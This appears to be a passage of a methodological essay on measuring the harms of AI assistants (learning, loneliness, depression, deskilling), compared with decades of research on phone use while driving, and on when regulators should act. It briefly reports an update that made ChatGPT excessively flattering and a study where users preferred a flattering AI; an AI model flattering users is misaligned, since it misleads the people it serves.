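Chance is a more serious concern. The p-values were 0.022 for satisfaction and 0.034 for advice-seeking. The researchers had registered satisfaction as an exploratory measure. The trial guidelines recommend a threshold of 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, because early false positives can mislead a young field. By that standard, both findings are only suggestive. If the fall of 0.19 points is real, it is a good example of a diffuse harm, since nobody could notice such a small change in their own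 life.

### Learning

The clearest harm found in a randomised trial is to learning. Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned classes, with nearly a thousand Turkish high school pupils in total, to practise mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, a version that gave hints designed by teachers, or no AI. Assigning whole classes limited the sharing of answers between groups.

Pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than the control group on the practice problems, but 17% lower on a later exam without AI. Pupils whose chatbot gave hints scored 127% higher in practice and did about as well as the control group on the exam. A trial that measured only practice performance would have found a large benefit from both versions. Changing how the assistant replied removed most of the harm, so researchers should compare behaviours as well as access.

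### When an experiment is acceptable

Asking a healthy adult to stop using an assistant for two weeks is a small imposition. The same request is harder to justify for someone who needs an assistant to read or write, or who uses one to cope with distress at night. Researchers can exclude such people, but then the results will not apply to them.

Varying an assistant's behaviour is acceptable when researchers don't know which version is better and have no reason to think either is dangerous. Nobody should assign suicidal users to an assistant that agrees life is hopeless. If the benefits of a new safeguard are uncertain, researchers can instead test it by introducing it for a random half of users first and stopping early if one group does clearly worse.

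Protecting participants also changes what a trial measures. Luettgau and colleagues filtered out potentially harmful advice before anyone saw it. Such advice appeared in 0.09% of the chatbot's messages and would have reached 22 people. Akbulut and colleagues noticed in a pilot that their assistant sometimes made conversations more emotionally intense, so they rewrote its instructions for every group. Both decisions were right, but they meant that the trials estimated the effects of assistants safer than the originals. Reassuring results from such trials shouldn't be applied to products without the same protections.

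Consent is simplest when people volunteer for a study. They can agree to receive one of several versions without knowing which, as they did in the flattery trial. Akbulut and colleagues also misled participants by telling them that a bonus depended on their performance, when everyone who finished received the full amount. Afterwards, the researchers explained the study's purpose, told participants which group they had been in and offered to delete their data.

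Companies can run experiments on users whose only consent was accepting the terms of service. The usual defence is that a company may give either version of an assistant to everyone without asking, so giving each version to half of users does no extra harm. This is convincing for a new menu or a slightly shorter reply, and the experiment at least produces knowledge. The defence is much weaker if the company suspects that one version could harm people, because giving that version to everyone would also be wrong. A general notice and a way to opt out seem sufficient for routine tests. Experiments that target users' distress or dependence should require explicit consent and independent ethical review, and those involving children should also require a parent's permission.

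### Why companies should publish the tests they run

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The company later said that users had seemed to like the update in small-scale tests, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. The tests may have measured people's preferences correctly. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled versions of an AI, 54.6% chose the flattering one to continue with. A company that judges an update by whether users like it and come back can therefore mistake a harmful change for an improvement.

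If companies published these tests, outsiders could at least see which outcomes were measured and ask for others, such as whether users followed bad advice or saw less of their friends. The trial guidelines distinguish between disclosing how a study was done, sharing its data and code, independently verifying it, and repeating it. Companies could disclose their methods and average results without releasing anyone's conversations. They should also register each safety-related test before it begins, because otherwise they could publish only the reassuring ones.

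Companies might object that publication would help competitors, or that evidence of harm would be used against them in court. They can manage the first problem by describing changes in general terms and publishing after a delay. The second is more serious, because a company that fears lawsuits may choose not to measure harm at all. A duty to publish would therefore work better alongside a duty to test major changes for specified harms.

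## Following users over months and years

Most trials of AI assistants have lasted no more than a few weeks, which is too short for a student to lose the ability to plan an essay or for a lonely user to lose touch with friends. Such changes build up gradually and may persist after the person stops using the assistant. Researchers have to measure the same people several times, because they cannot tell from a single measurement whether a user has become lonelier or was always that lonely.

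In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, giving up AI helped long-standing ChatGPT users most, but the benefit did not detectably depend on how much time people spent with AI each day. This is weak evidence that the effect grows over months or years, since people who signed up early may differ from later users in other ways.

### A cohort study from recruitment to analysis

In a cohort study, researchers follow a group of people over time and compare those with different exposures. To find out whether assistants make adults lonelier or worse at writing, they would recruit people who have never used an assistant and measure their mood, loneliness and unaided writing before anyone starts. *Living with AI Companions*, a year-long study of people who used the chatbot platform Character.AI, lacked these initial measurements because all of its participants had already used the platform for over a month,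 and half for more than a year, before the first survey.

Next, the researchers need a log of each person's AI use. Self-reports are a poor substitute because someone who feels low may remember more of the evenings they spent with a chatbot. But a phone log misses conversations on a work computer, so Parikh and colleagues propose using both.

The researchers would repeat the questionnaires every few months. They would also repeat the writing test, under supervision so that nobody could use an assistant. Each test would have a new topic of equal difficulty, so that people did not improve just by practising the same task.

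Some participants will drop out, and this can hide a harm. Suppose 150 of 1,000 users and 100 of 1,000 non-users become depressed. If half of the depressed users leave the study, along with a fifth of everyone else, including the depressed non-users, then 75 of the remaining 755 users and 80 of the remaining 800 non-users are depressed. Both rates are about 10%, so the data no longer show the harm. Real dropout can be much heavier. In *Living with AI Companions*, only 439 of 1,182 people answered the second survey, mostly because the others had left the website the researchers used to recruit them. People who used chatbots more intensively at the start were less likely to return, and so were people with higher well-being. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but no adjustment can show what happened to the people who left.

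Analysis is difficult when earlier use has changed a confounder. Suppose that researchers survey 1,000 people after six months and count how many are depressed at the end of the year:

| At six months | Heavy use afterwards | Light use afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Lonely | 300 people, 60 depressed | 100 people, 20 depressed |
| Not lonely | 200 people, 10 depressed | 400 people, 20 depressed |

Overall, 14% of the heavy users and 8% of the light users are depressed. But the risk is 20% for lonely people and 5% for everyone else, regardless of later use. Comparing people who were equally lonely at six months correctly shows that use in the second half of the year was harmless.

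Comparing only people who were equally lonely at six months can hide harm from using the assistant during those six months. Suppose 500 people used it heavily in that period and 500 used it lightly. Heavy use made some people lonely, so 250 of the heavy users were lonely at six months, compared with 150 of the light users. If the risk of depression is 20% for lonely people and 5% for everyone else, it averages 12.5% among heavy users and 9.5% among light users. Comparing only equally lonely people removes this 3-point difference, because early use raised the risk of depression by making people lonely.

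Weighting solves the problem by counting each person in inverse proportion to how common their later use was among people like them. A quarter of the lonely people became light users, so each of them counts four times. The other three quarters became heavy users, so each counts one and a third times. Each group now represents all 400 lonely people. After the same weighting for people who were not lonely, the risk is 11% with either kind of later use, and the harm from early use remains visible. The method requires researchers to measure loneliness, and everything else that influences both later use and depression, before the later use begins.

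### Doctors who worked with AI and then without it

The best-known evidence that AI can erode a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced AI that marked suspected growths on the doctor's screen. The AI was switched on only on certain dates, so the same doctors kept doing some examinations without it.

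Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the 648 they did without AI in the three months after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Loss of skill is only one possible explanation for the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, though adjusting for age and sex did not remove the fall. The doctors may also have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel. The two centres with the highest initial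 rates had the largest falls, which could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high figures to be followed by more ordinary ones.

The examinations with AI add to the doubt, because doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI a few months earlier. Chance could explain the difference. If the doctors had only become worse at working without AI, their detection rate with it should have been at least as high as the earlier rate. A change in patients or workload would have lowered detection both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that AI improves detection less than randomised trials imply, because the doctors in those trials had become worse at working without it. Data from similar centres that had no AI during the same months could have helped to settle which explanation is right.

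Even if the doctors did perform worse, they may have changed how they worked without losing any skill. In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who can rely on AI to spot growths may shift their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. A doctor who has stopped looking as carefully could recover much faster than one who can no longer recognise an adenoma. In their reply, the Polish researchers described their study as a source of hypotheses to test.

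Two other studies found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before and 27.2% afterwards (odds ratio 0.93, interval 0.76 to 1.12). Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone. Their measure would miss a decline in spotting smaller polyps. The experienced doctors' detection rate had not risen while they used AI, so they may never have relied on it.

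Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a Japanese hospital that installed AI in half of its examination rooms. As in Poland, doctors worked both with and without it, yet their unaided detection did not decline over three years. Doctors could have improved for other reasons in that time, which could hide a loss of skill. Patients may also have differed between the rooms with AI and those without. Doctors found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura attributes this difference mainly to unmeasured confounding. A lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors looks doubtful, but a temporary one is still possible.

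None of these results shows how much skill, if any, people lose by using ChatGPT. The colonoscopy systems only point at part of an image, and the doctor does the rest of the examination. An assistant can write an entire essay, so its user may get much less practice. On the other hand, many people use assistants for tasks they never did well or often, so they may have less skill to lose. Students, unlike experts, may never acquire the skill, as a randomised trial of maths practice suggested. The studies are more useful as models for research, because they directly measured people's unaided performance before and after they had worked with AI.

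### Differences between people and changes within them

Research on mood has relied more on surveys. In *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (2026), Perlis, Gunning and colleagues analysed answers from 20,847 people in spring 2025. Of those who used AI daily, 32.0% had at least moderate depressive symptoms, compared with 25.9% of the rest. After adjustment for characteristics such as age, education and income, the odds ratio was 1.29, with an interval from 1.15 to 1.46.

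Average scores differed by only about one point on a 27-point scale. The difference was no larger for people who used AI several times a day than for those who used it once a day, although one would expect a larger difference if each use added to the harm. When the researchers analyzed personal, work and school use separately, only personal use was significantly linked to symptoms.

Other surveys also suggest that the purpose of AI use matters more than its frequency. *Beyond Frequency* found no association between overall use and depressive symptoms among Chinese university students. Students who used AI to search for information had slightly fewer symptoms, and those who used it for companionship had slightly more. In contrast, *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* reports that older people in Guangzhou who used AI for company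 were less lonely than those who did not. Among the users, those who were more emotionally dependent on it were lonelier.

All of these associations are cross-sectional: researchers measured use and mood at the same time and compared different people. Such a comparison can suggest the opposite of the effect on each person. Suppose Clara usually rates her loneliness at 7 out of 10 and chats for ten hours a week, while Daniel rates his at 3 and chats for two. Whenever either chats for two hours more than usual, their loneliness drops by half a point. A survey would find that the heavier user is lonelier, even though chatting makes both less lonely.

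Researchers find the effect within people by comparing each person's answers with that person's average. This removes stable differences between people, as in a case-crossover study, but not the effect of events such as a divorce.

Repeated surveys do not guarantee such a comparison. In *Living with AI Companions*, initial use did not directly predict well-being a year later. The significant links were between use, time with other people and well-being measured in the same follow-up survey, so they are weak evidence of which came first. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* used three surveys. Students who felt supported by chatbots were later less lonely in one analysis, but they also became more socially anxious, which predicted more loneliness. The model that would have isolated changes within each student produced no solution, so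 lasting differences between students could explain both findings.

Researchers can also study what people write over time. *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, from the Finnish research institute HIIT, describes a comparison of Reddit posts by users of the companion app Replika with posts by similar people who did not use it. The users' posts came to show more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. However, in separate interviews, users of AI companions often said they had turned to them when they were lonely, grieving or going through a break-up. Matching people on their posts would not have accounted for these circumstances if the posts did not mention them.

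### Three checks on the depression survey

The association that Perlis and colleagues found could come from hidden confounding. Researchers can test for this with a negative-control outcome, an outcome that the exposure cannot have caused but that the suspected confounders would affect. For daily AI use, a good choice would be depression that a doctor diagnosed before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

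Suppose medical records show that 18% of daily users and 15% of other people were diagnosed with depression before ChatGPT was released. The relative risk is 1.2, and ChatGPT cannot be the reason. People already prone to depression must have been more likely to become daily users. A relative risk of 1 would be reassuring, but it would not rule out a confounder that appeared later, such as losing a job in 2024.

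Advanced adenomas are a possible negative control in the Polish colonoscopy study. They are larger or more abnormal than other adenomas, so even an inattentive doctor should miss few of them. If the later patients had fewer growths, advanced adenomas should have become rarer too. Doctors found 0.062 per examination before AI and 0.063 afterwards, which seems to count against a change in patients but is too imprecise to rule one out. The interval for the difference extends about 0.03 in each direction, while a fall of a fifth, in line with the fall in overall detection, would have been only 0.013.

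The second check is the E-value, which measures how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain away a result. It starts from the relative risk, RR:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

Depression was common in the survey, so the odds ratio of 1.29 overstates the relative risk. With a risk of 25.9% among people who did not use AI daily, the relative risk is 1.29 ÷ (0.741 + 0.259 × 1.29), or about 1.20. The E-value is then 1.20 + √(1.20 × 0.20), or 1.69. After adjustment for what the survey measured, a hidden confounder could explain the whole association if it multiplied the risk of depression by 1.69 and was 1.69 times as common among daily users. If one of these links were weaker, the other would have to be stronger. A confounder with both links equal to E can inflate a relative risk by at most E² ÷ (2E − 1), and the E-value formula comes from setting this equal to the relative risk and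 solving for E.

Researchers should also calculate the E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearer to 1. Here that end is an odds ratio of 1.15, which converts to a relative risk of 1.11 and gives an E-value of about 1.45. An unmeasured confounder associated with both the exposure and the outcome by a risk ratio of about 1.45 each could therefore make the result non-significant.

An E-value of 1.69 is low for depression. If a history of depression made current depression four times as likely, and 31% of daily users but 20% of other people had such a history, the relative risk would be 1.2 even if AI had no effect. The survey did not adjust for past diagnoses, so this explanation is quite plausible. A high E-value would not prove harm, because the calculation does not account for reverse causation, dropout or measurement error.

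The third check uses time order. If AI use causes depression, people who use it more should later become more depressed than others who started with the same symptoms. If depression causes AI use, people with more symptoms should later increase their use. Perlis and colleagues questioned each person only once and acknowledge that their data fit either direction equally well.

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* tested whether chatbot use predicts later loneliness and whether loneliness predicts later chatbot use, and its results suggest that each may influence the other. The researchers surveyed 2,149 people up to four times at four-month intervals, and 979 answered every survey (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). Chatbot use predicted later loneliness only when they measured loneliness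 with a single question about emotional isolation, not with a broader measure of social connection. They describe their analyses as exploratory, so the apparent harm needs confirmation in new data.

Repeated surveys can also fail to show which change came first. If people turn to a chatbot within days of feeling low, surveys four months apart will record both changes at once. A crude first measurement can also make harmless chatbot use look like a cause of isolation. Two people may give the same answer to a single question about isolation although one is lonelier, and the lonelier person is more likely both to use chatbots and to report more isolation in the next survey.

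### When nearly everyone is a user

These comparisons need people who use assistants little or not at all, who are becoming scarce. In the survey by Perlis and colleagues, 54.4% of American adults had never used AI. Parikh and colleagues cite another survey in which 57% already used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. Researchers studying phones and crashes did not have this problem, because even a driver who phones every day is off the phone for much of their driving time. Someone who has used an assistant daily for three years may have no comparable period without its influence.

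The remaining non-users will also become less like everyone else. In the survey by Perlis and colleagues, 14% of people aged 25 to 44 used AI daily, compared with under 4% of those aged 65 or over. If 95% of adults eventually use assistants, the other 5% may be mostly very old, ill, poor or opposed to the technology. A small comparison group also makes estimates less precise. In a study of 10,000 people with a 10% risk of depression, the margin of error for the difference between users and non-users is about 1.2 percentage points if half of them are users and 2.7 points if 95% are.

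Researchers could still compare heavy users with light users, or people who use assistants for different purposes. But if even light use weakens a skill, both groups will have lost some of it, and the comparison will show only the additional loss from heavy use.

Researchers therefore most urgently need to measure people before they start using assistants. The depression survey recorded the mood of 11,338 people who had never used AI, and this baseline would be valuable if researchers could find them again after some had started. Long-running health studies that began before 2022 already have such baselines and could add questions about assistants and, with participants' permission, collect usage logs. Children are especially important to study because every year there is a new group who have not yet used an assistant. Researchers should test their unaided writing, arithmetic and planning,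 and ask about their mood, sleep and friendships.

Schools and exam boards may still hold supervised exam scripts from before ChatGPT. To use them, researchers would have to set some of the same questions again under the same conditions, and have markers grade old and new answers together without knowing the year. A fall in scores could be due to assistants, but also to changes in teaching or to school closures during the pandemic. Researchers would therefore need to link the new scores to each pupil's assistant use and earlier results, which is possible only if schools keep those records.

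## Judging mixed evidence and deciding when to act

A study that follows people for years may report its results only after governments and companies have had to decide. Some governments restricted phones in cars before anyone had a good estimate of the risk, and researchers still disagree about part of that risk.

### A timeline of the phone evidence

One of the earliest experiments was *Interference between concurrent tasks of driving and telephoning* (Brown, Tickner and Simmonds, 1969). Men judged whether their car would fit through gaps of different widths while checking short sentences for accuracy over the phone. They steered about as well as usual, but they drove more slowly and were worse at recognising gaps that were too narrow. No one published a large estimate of the effect on crashes until 1997.

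| Year | Evidence | Phones and laws at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Experiment finds worse judgement of gaps during calls | Very few cars have phones |
| 1978, 1985 | Industry-sponsored surveys find no added risk | Mobile phones still rare |
| 1991 | Maclure publishes the case-crossover design | Ownership starting to grow quickly |
| 1997 | Toronto study estimates a relative risk of 4.3 during calls | Over 30 million users in North America; Brazil, Israel and Australia already have restrictions |
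| 2005 | Perth study finds an odds ratio of 4.1 for crashes that lead to hospital visits | Hand-held phones illegal at the wheel in most EU countries, all Australian states, New York, New Jersey and Washington, DC |
| 2006 | Cameras in 100 cars give 1.3 for talking and 2.8 for dialling | Smartphones had 2% of the market in 2005 |
| 2018 | Matched camera data give 1.16 for talking and 2.22 for texting | Smartphones had reached 81% in 2016 |
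| 2026 | Study links album releases to 15% more traffic deaths, but later albums do not fit the pattern | 21 US states prohibit holding a phone while driving |

The two industry surveys that Redelmeier and Tibshirani cite were weak evidence of safety. If phone owners spent 2% of their driving time on calls, and a call quadrupled the risk, their overall crash rate would rise by only 0.02 × 3, or 6%. Ordinary differences between phone owners and other drivers could easily hide an increase that small.

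Some governments acted long before the evidence was good. In a 2001 commentary, Redelmeier and Tibshirani remarked that many countries had passed their laws on far less evidence than was available by then.

### Why it took so long

For the first two decades, researchers lacked a good method for studying an exposure as brief as a phone call, and they had few phones to study. Maclure published the case-crossover design in 1991, and the Toronto team began recruiting drivers for such a study in July 1994. Researchers studying AI assistants do not face this delay, because the main designs already exist and more than a billion people use the products.

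The second cause of delay was poor access to records. According to IIHS's *1st Evidence of Effects of Cell Phone Use on Injury Crashes* (2005), the institute first tried to do its study in the United States, but American phone companies would not release billing records even with the drivers' permission, so the researchers went to Perth. Official crash reports were a poor substitute because, according to the US National Safety Council (NSC), a report may stay unchanged even after investigators establish that the driver was using a phone. Researchers studying AI assistants already face the same problem, since companies hold the logs and medical records rarely mention a chatbot. This is also the easiest delay for governments and companies to remove, because the records exist.

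Crashes are rare, which slowed even the best-equipped studies. The cameras in SHRP 2 recorded 3,593 drivers, but the matched analysis had only 21 crashes during hand-held calls. Severe injuries related to assistants are probably rare too. But an assistant's maker already has logs for more people than any camera study could recruit, so if those logs were linked to hospital records, rarity should be much less of an obstacle.

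Researchers also spent years disputing what to compare phone use with. They argued over how much of the control window the Toronto drivers had spent driving, and later over whether to compare texting with perfect driving or ordinary driving. Such disputes are likely to be worse with assistants, because someone who didn't use one might have asked a friend, used a search engine or done nothing. Researchers could shorten them by stating their comparisons in advance and reporting results for more than one.

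Finally, drivers' phone use changed while researchers were studying it. The long dispute was about talking, which is now a small part of what drivers do with phones. IIHS analysed data from driving apps for 15,301 two-vehicle crashes between 2021 and 2024. In the last 30 seconds before impact, the apps recorded 106 calls, hand-held and hands-free combined, and 590 cases of drivers tapping, swiping or otherwise handling the phone. In a separate survey, nearly a quarter of drivers said they had watched a video while driving in the past month.

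An AI assistant may be replaced before a study of it is published. The album study by Patel and colleagues used data on deaths up to 2022. They analysed the data in early 2024, released a working paper in February 2026 and published in a journal that August. GPT-4o was in ChatGPT for only about 15 months before OpenAI first replaced it, so a study with the same timetable would describe a model that most people no longer used. In a University of Cambridge account, J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University complains that research on digital products can be out of date before it is finished. Researchers can reduce the problem by studying features that outlast a model, such as flattery, memory of earlier conversations or session length, but they would still have to check that a new model with the same feature has the same effect.

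### Combining designs whose biases differ

When every available study has a flaw, researchers can look for studies with different flaws. Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, define triangulation as combining approaches whose main sources of bias are unrelated. Agreement is most convincing when the biases would push the results in opposite directions.

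Suppose a case-crossover study finds that long conversations with an assistant multiply the risk of emergency care for self-harm by 1.5. Distress leads people both to chat and to harm themselves, so the true figure is probably lower. A study of outages, using linked records, gives a relative risk of 1.2. Some users will have switched to another assistant and others may have been upset at losing the service, so this figure is probably too low. If both judgements are right, the true relative risk is between 1.2 and 1.5, ignoring chance error. A second case-crossover study that also gave 1.5 would add much less than the outage study, because distress would inflate both case-crossover results.

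*A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* recommends choosing study designs in advance and running them together. Researchers studying phones and crash risk never did this, and their studies came out years apart and defined phone use differently. Researchers studying AI assistants can still plan their studies this way.

Triangulation is different from averaging, which can obscure real differences between studies. *Risk of Accidents or Chronic Disorders From Improper Use of Mobile Phones* (Cao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) pooled studies of accidents among phone users and obtained a relative risk of 1.37, with an interval from 1.22 to 1.55. The interval is narrow, but about 97% of the variation between the results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. The accidents included car crashes, motorcycle crashes and explosions.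 Averaging also obscures differences between the studies of talking at the wheel. The average of the Toronto, Perth, 100-car and matched SHRP 2 estimates, weighted by their precision, is 2.3, with an interval from 1.8 to 2.9, and all four estimates lie outside that interval.

Trusting only one kind of study can mislead too. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar disagreement about social media. Observational studies often find worrying associations, randomised trials tend to find small, conflicting or null effects, and reviewers tend to favour the trials. Randomisation removes confounding, but a trial that pays one teenager to leave a platform cannot show what would happen if all her friends left as well, so the two kinds of study may be measuring different effects.

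### What is settled about phones

Here are the main results for talking on a phone, with the direction in which each is most likely to be wrong:

| Design | Estimate for talking | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| Driving simulators | Reactions 0.3 to 0.4 seconds slower | Overstates the danger, because drivers cannot choose when to talk |
| Billing records, Toronto and Perth | 4.3 (3.0 to 6.5) and 4.1 (2.2 to 7.7) | Probably too high, because of stress and part-time driving; errors in timing work the other way |
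| Cameras, mostly near-crashes | 1.3 (0.9 to 1.8) | Too low for crashes if slow reactions turn near-crashes into crashes |
| Cameras, matched crashes | 1.16 (0.50 to 2.70) | Fairly small, but the estimate is very imprecise |
| Price change at 9 pm | No increase found; upper limit 3.0 | Limit too low if drivers' calls rose less than assumed |
| Comparison of regions | No consistent effect | Could be large in either direction |

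The billing studies' estimates are probably too high and the near-crash study's is probably too low, which suggests a relative risk between 1.3 and 4. The price study and the matched camera study are both evidence for the lower half of that range.

Owens and colleagues also made a comparison much like the Toronto one, but used video to confirm that people were driving. In 84 crashes, the driver had also been driving at about the same time the day before. Four of these drivers were on a hand-held call just before the crash, and four were on one the previous day. The odds ratio is therefore 1.00, but with so few calls the interval runs from 0.25 to 4.00.

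In their 2001 commentary, Redelmeier and Tibshirani argued that their own estimate was more likely to be too low, partly because drivers who feared liability had refused to take part, which they thought could hide a risk ten times as high. National crash totals can test this claim, though they are a poor guide to small effects. In 2005, when 10% of American drivers were on the phone at any moment, a relative risk of 43 would have made crashes more than five times as common as without phones, and no such increase occurred. They also argued that people tend to phone when the road is easy. This is plausible, but matching for road conditions in the camera studies lowered the estimates instead of raising them, so other biases were probably stronger.

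Studies have established that texting or dialing, which takes drivers' eyes off the road, raises their risk and is more dangerous than talking. The size of the increase is less certain. Researchers still dispute whether talking causes crashes at all in ordinary driving, and whether a hands-free phone makes the same conversation any safer. The effect of talking may depend on the kind of crash. Owens and colleagues describe an early analysis of the SHRP 2 recordings in which drivers who were talking had a tenth of the usual odds of hitting or nearly hitting the vehicle in front. In a separate experiment, drivers looked straight ahead more during calls and scanned their surroundings less, which might help them notice brake lights but make them less likely to see a cyclist coming from the side.

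### From a relative risk to a person or a product

Suppose 100 drivers would have crashed in some period without their phones, and calls multiply the risk by 4.3. Then 430 drivers will crash, and 330 of those crashes, or 77%, are extra. In general, the share of exposed cases due to the exposure is (x − 1)/x, where x is the relative risk. With a relative risk of 1.3, the share is 0.3/1.3, or 23%. If a court knew only that a driver had crashed during a call, and had to decide whether the call was more likely than not to blame, it would say yes if it believed the first estimate and no if it believed the second.

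The formula assumes that the relative risk is causal and applies to the case in question. The Toronto estimate comes from daytime collisions without injuries, and it counts any call in the previous ten minutes, even one that had already ended. The formula also assumes that the exposure never prevents an event or brings one forward. If a conversation with an assistant causes a crisis in January that would otherwise have come in March, the number of people who have a crisis that year stays the same. The relative risk for the year is then 1, and the formula gives a share of zero even though the conversation brought on the crisis.

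Even when all these assumptions hold, the formula does not identify the victims. It gives 77% for any driver who crashed during a call, whether they ran off an empty road or were hit from behind at a red light. To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs evidence about the particular crash, such as video of where the driver was looking. Redelmeier and Tibshirani did not know who was at fault in the collisions they studied, and they pointed out that a call might only make it harder for a driver to avoid a collision caused by someone else's mistake.

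The average can also hide differences between products. Suppose half of all users use assistant A, which multiplies the risk of some injury by 1.6, and the other half use assistant B, which has no effect. If the two groups are otherwise alike, a study that records only "AI use" will find a relative risk of 1.3 and attribute 23% of these injuries among users to AI. The correct share is 38% for A's users and zero for B's. Researchers therefore need to record which product and version each person used, and compare them directly.

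The formula also cannot divide blame between several causes. If a driver is both on the phone and drunk, and each multiplies the risk by 4.3, taking away the phone would prevent 77% of such crashes, and so would taking away the alcohol. The shares add up to 154% because many of the crashes would not have happened without both. Likewise, a patient may take too much of a medicine because an assistant gave a wrong dose and the pharmacy's label was hard to read. How much the AI company and the pharmacy should each pay depends on their duties, which a relative risk does not measure.

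A regulator can prevent harm without identifying individual victims. If an AI assistant has a fault that causes 200 extra injuries a year, requiring the company to fix it will prevent those injuries even if nobody ever learns who would have been hurt.

### Acting early or waiting

The argument for acting early is that people are being hurt while researchers debate, including some who never chose the risk. Redelmeier and Tibshirani noted that for every ten drivers killed on Ontario's roads, five passengers and two pedestrians also died. In 1997 they warned against using their study to justify restrictions. By 2001 they thought restrictions might be justified, and complained that the cautious wording of their research had given "plenty of fodder" to opponents of such laws.

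Requiring proof of harm before acting can also reward companies for preventing research. According to the University of Cambridge, Amy Orben and J. Nathan Matias argue that technology companies underfund safety research and obstruct access to data, then cite the lack of evidence when governments try to act. They propose a standard of "minimum viable evidence" for starting to test remedies. Panels of experts or members of the public could set the standard, and would lower it for a company that obstructed independent research and was secretive about its own tests, so that companies would no longer benefit from withholding data. But secrecy is not evidence of harm, and a small company may publish little because it has few staff, so a lower standard makes more sense for trying out a warning than for banning a product.

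The strongest reason to wait is that early evidence can suggest the wrong remedy. The Toronto and Perth studies found no safety advantage in hands-free phones, and Redelmeier and Tibshirani wrote that their data did not support laws that restricted only hand-held ones. A government that followed this evidence would have banned both or neither. Camera studies later found that handling the phone was the more dangerous part, so laws against only hand-held phones may have had the better target, even though the earlier studies had seemed to discredit them.

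Restrictions also take away benefits. In the 1990s, Canadians made half a million emergency calls a year from mobile phones. An exemption for emergency calls can preserve this benefit. Restrictions may also lead drivers to replace their calls with other distractions. UDLAP's *Translating Scientific Evidence into Effective Policies for Health and Technology* summarises a similar argument by Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski about digital platforms, that strict rules can reduce what people gain from them while inaction can let harm continue.

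Some measures need less evidence than others. In the invented country described earlier, 6 million people asked an assistant about medicines, and this caused 216 extra severe poisonings a year. Suppose nobody is sure whether this harm is real. If it is, a reminder to check the dose with a pharmacist would prevent half of it, or 108 poisonings. Whether or not the harm is real, the reminder would waste people's time and put some off asking useful questions. A regulator judges this loss as bad as 20 poisonings. The reminder is worth having if the probability that the harm is real is above 20/108, or about 19%.

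Blocking all questions about medicines would prevent all 216 poisonings, but suppose the lost benefits were as bad as 150 poisonings. The block would then be justified only if the probability exceeded 150/216, or 69%. A regulator who put it at 50% should require the reminder and reject the block. People will disagree about the 20 and the 150, but writing the numbers down at least shows whether they disagree about the evidence or about the value of the product.

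At a probability of 50%, each year without the reminder causes an expected net harm equivalent to 34 poisonings (half of 108, minus 20). Waiting for a better study is justified only if the study could change the decision and the reminder would be hard to withdraw later.

### Measures that governments and companies can test and withdraw

A measure that is easy to withdraw can also produce the missing evidence. The company could show the reminder to a random half of its 6 million users for a fixed period and link both halves to hospital records. If the harm is real, the half without the reminder would have 468 poisonings a year and the other half 414. The trial would need nearly two and a half years to reach 80% power, which is longer than many models stay in use. If the measure expired after twelve months, it would probably end before anyone knew whether it worked. In the meantime, researchers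 could measure something more common, such as how often people check a dose before taking it.

Phone laws offer a similar opportunity because American states adopt them at different times. IIHS says bans on holding a phone are more effective than narrower bans and easier to enforce, since an officer doesn't have to know what the driver was doing with the phone. IIHS's *New ways to measure driver cellphone use could yield better data* suggests using data from driving apps to check whether drivers change their behaviour after a law takes effect. The same check for an assistant would show whether a limit on session length reduced long conversations or just sent people to a rival product.

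Some measures are harder to undo than they look. If a company withdraws a companion chatbot and restores it a month later, users who thought they had lost it for good will still have grieved. Such measures need stronger evidence or a gradual introduction.

A company needs very little evidence of harm to justify keeping records. It could store the times of conversations, the model version and the settings in use, with strict limits on access and a date for deletion. Without these records, researchers would have no way to reconstruct who was exposed to what if the suspected harm turned out to be real. The company can delete them early if the suspicion turns out to be wrong.
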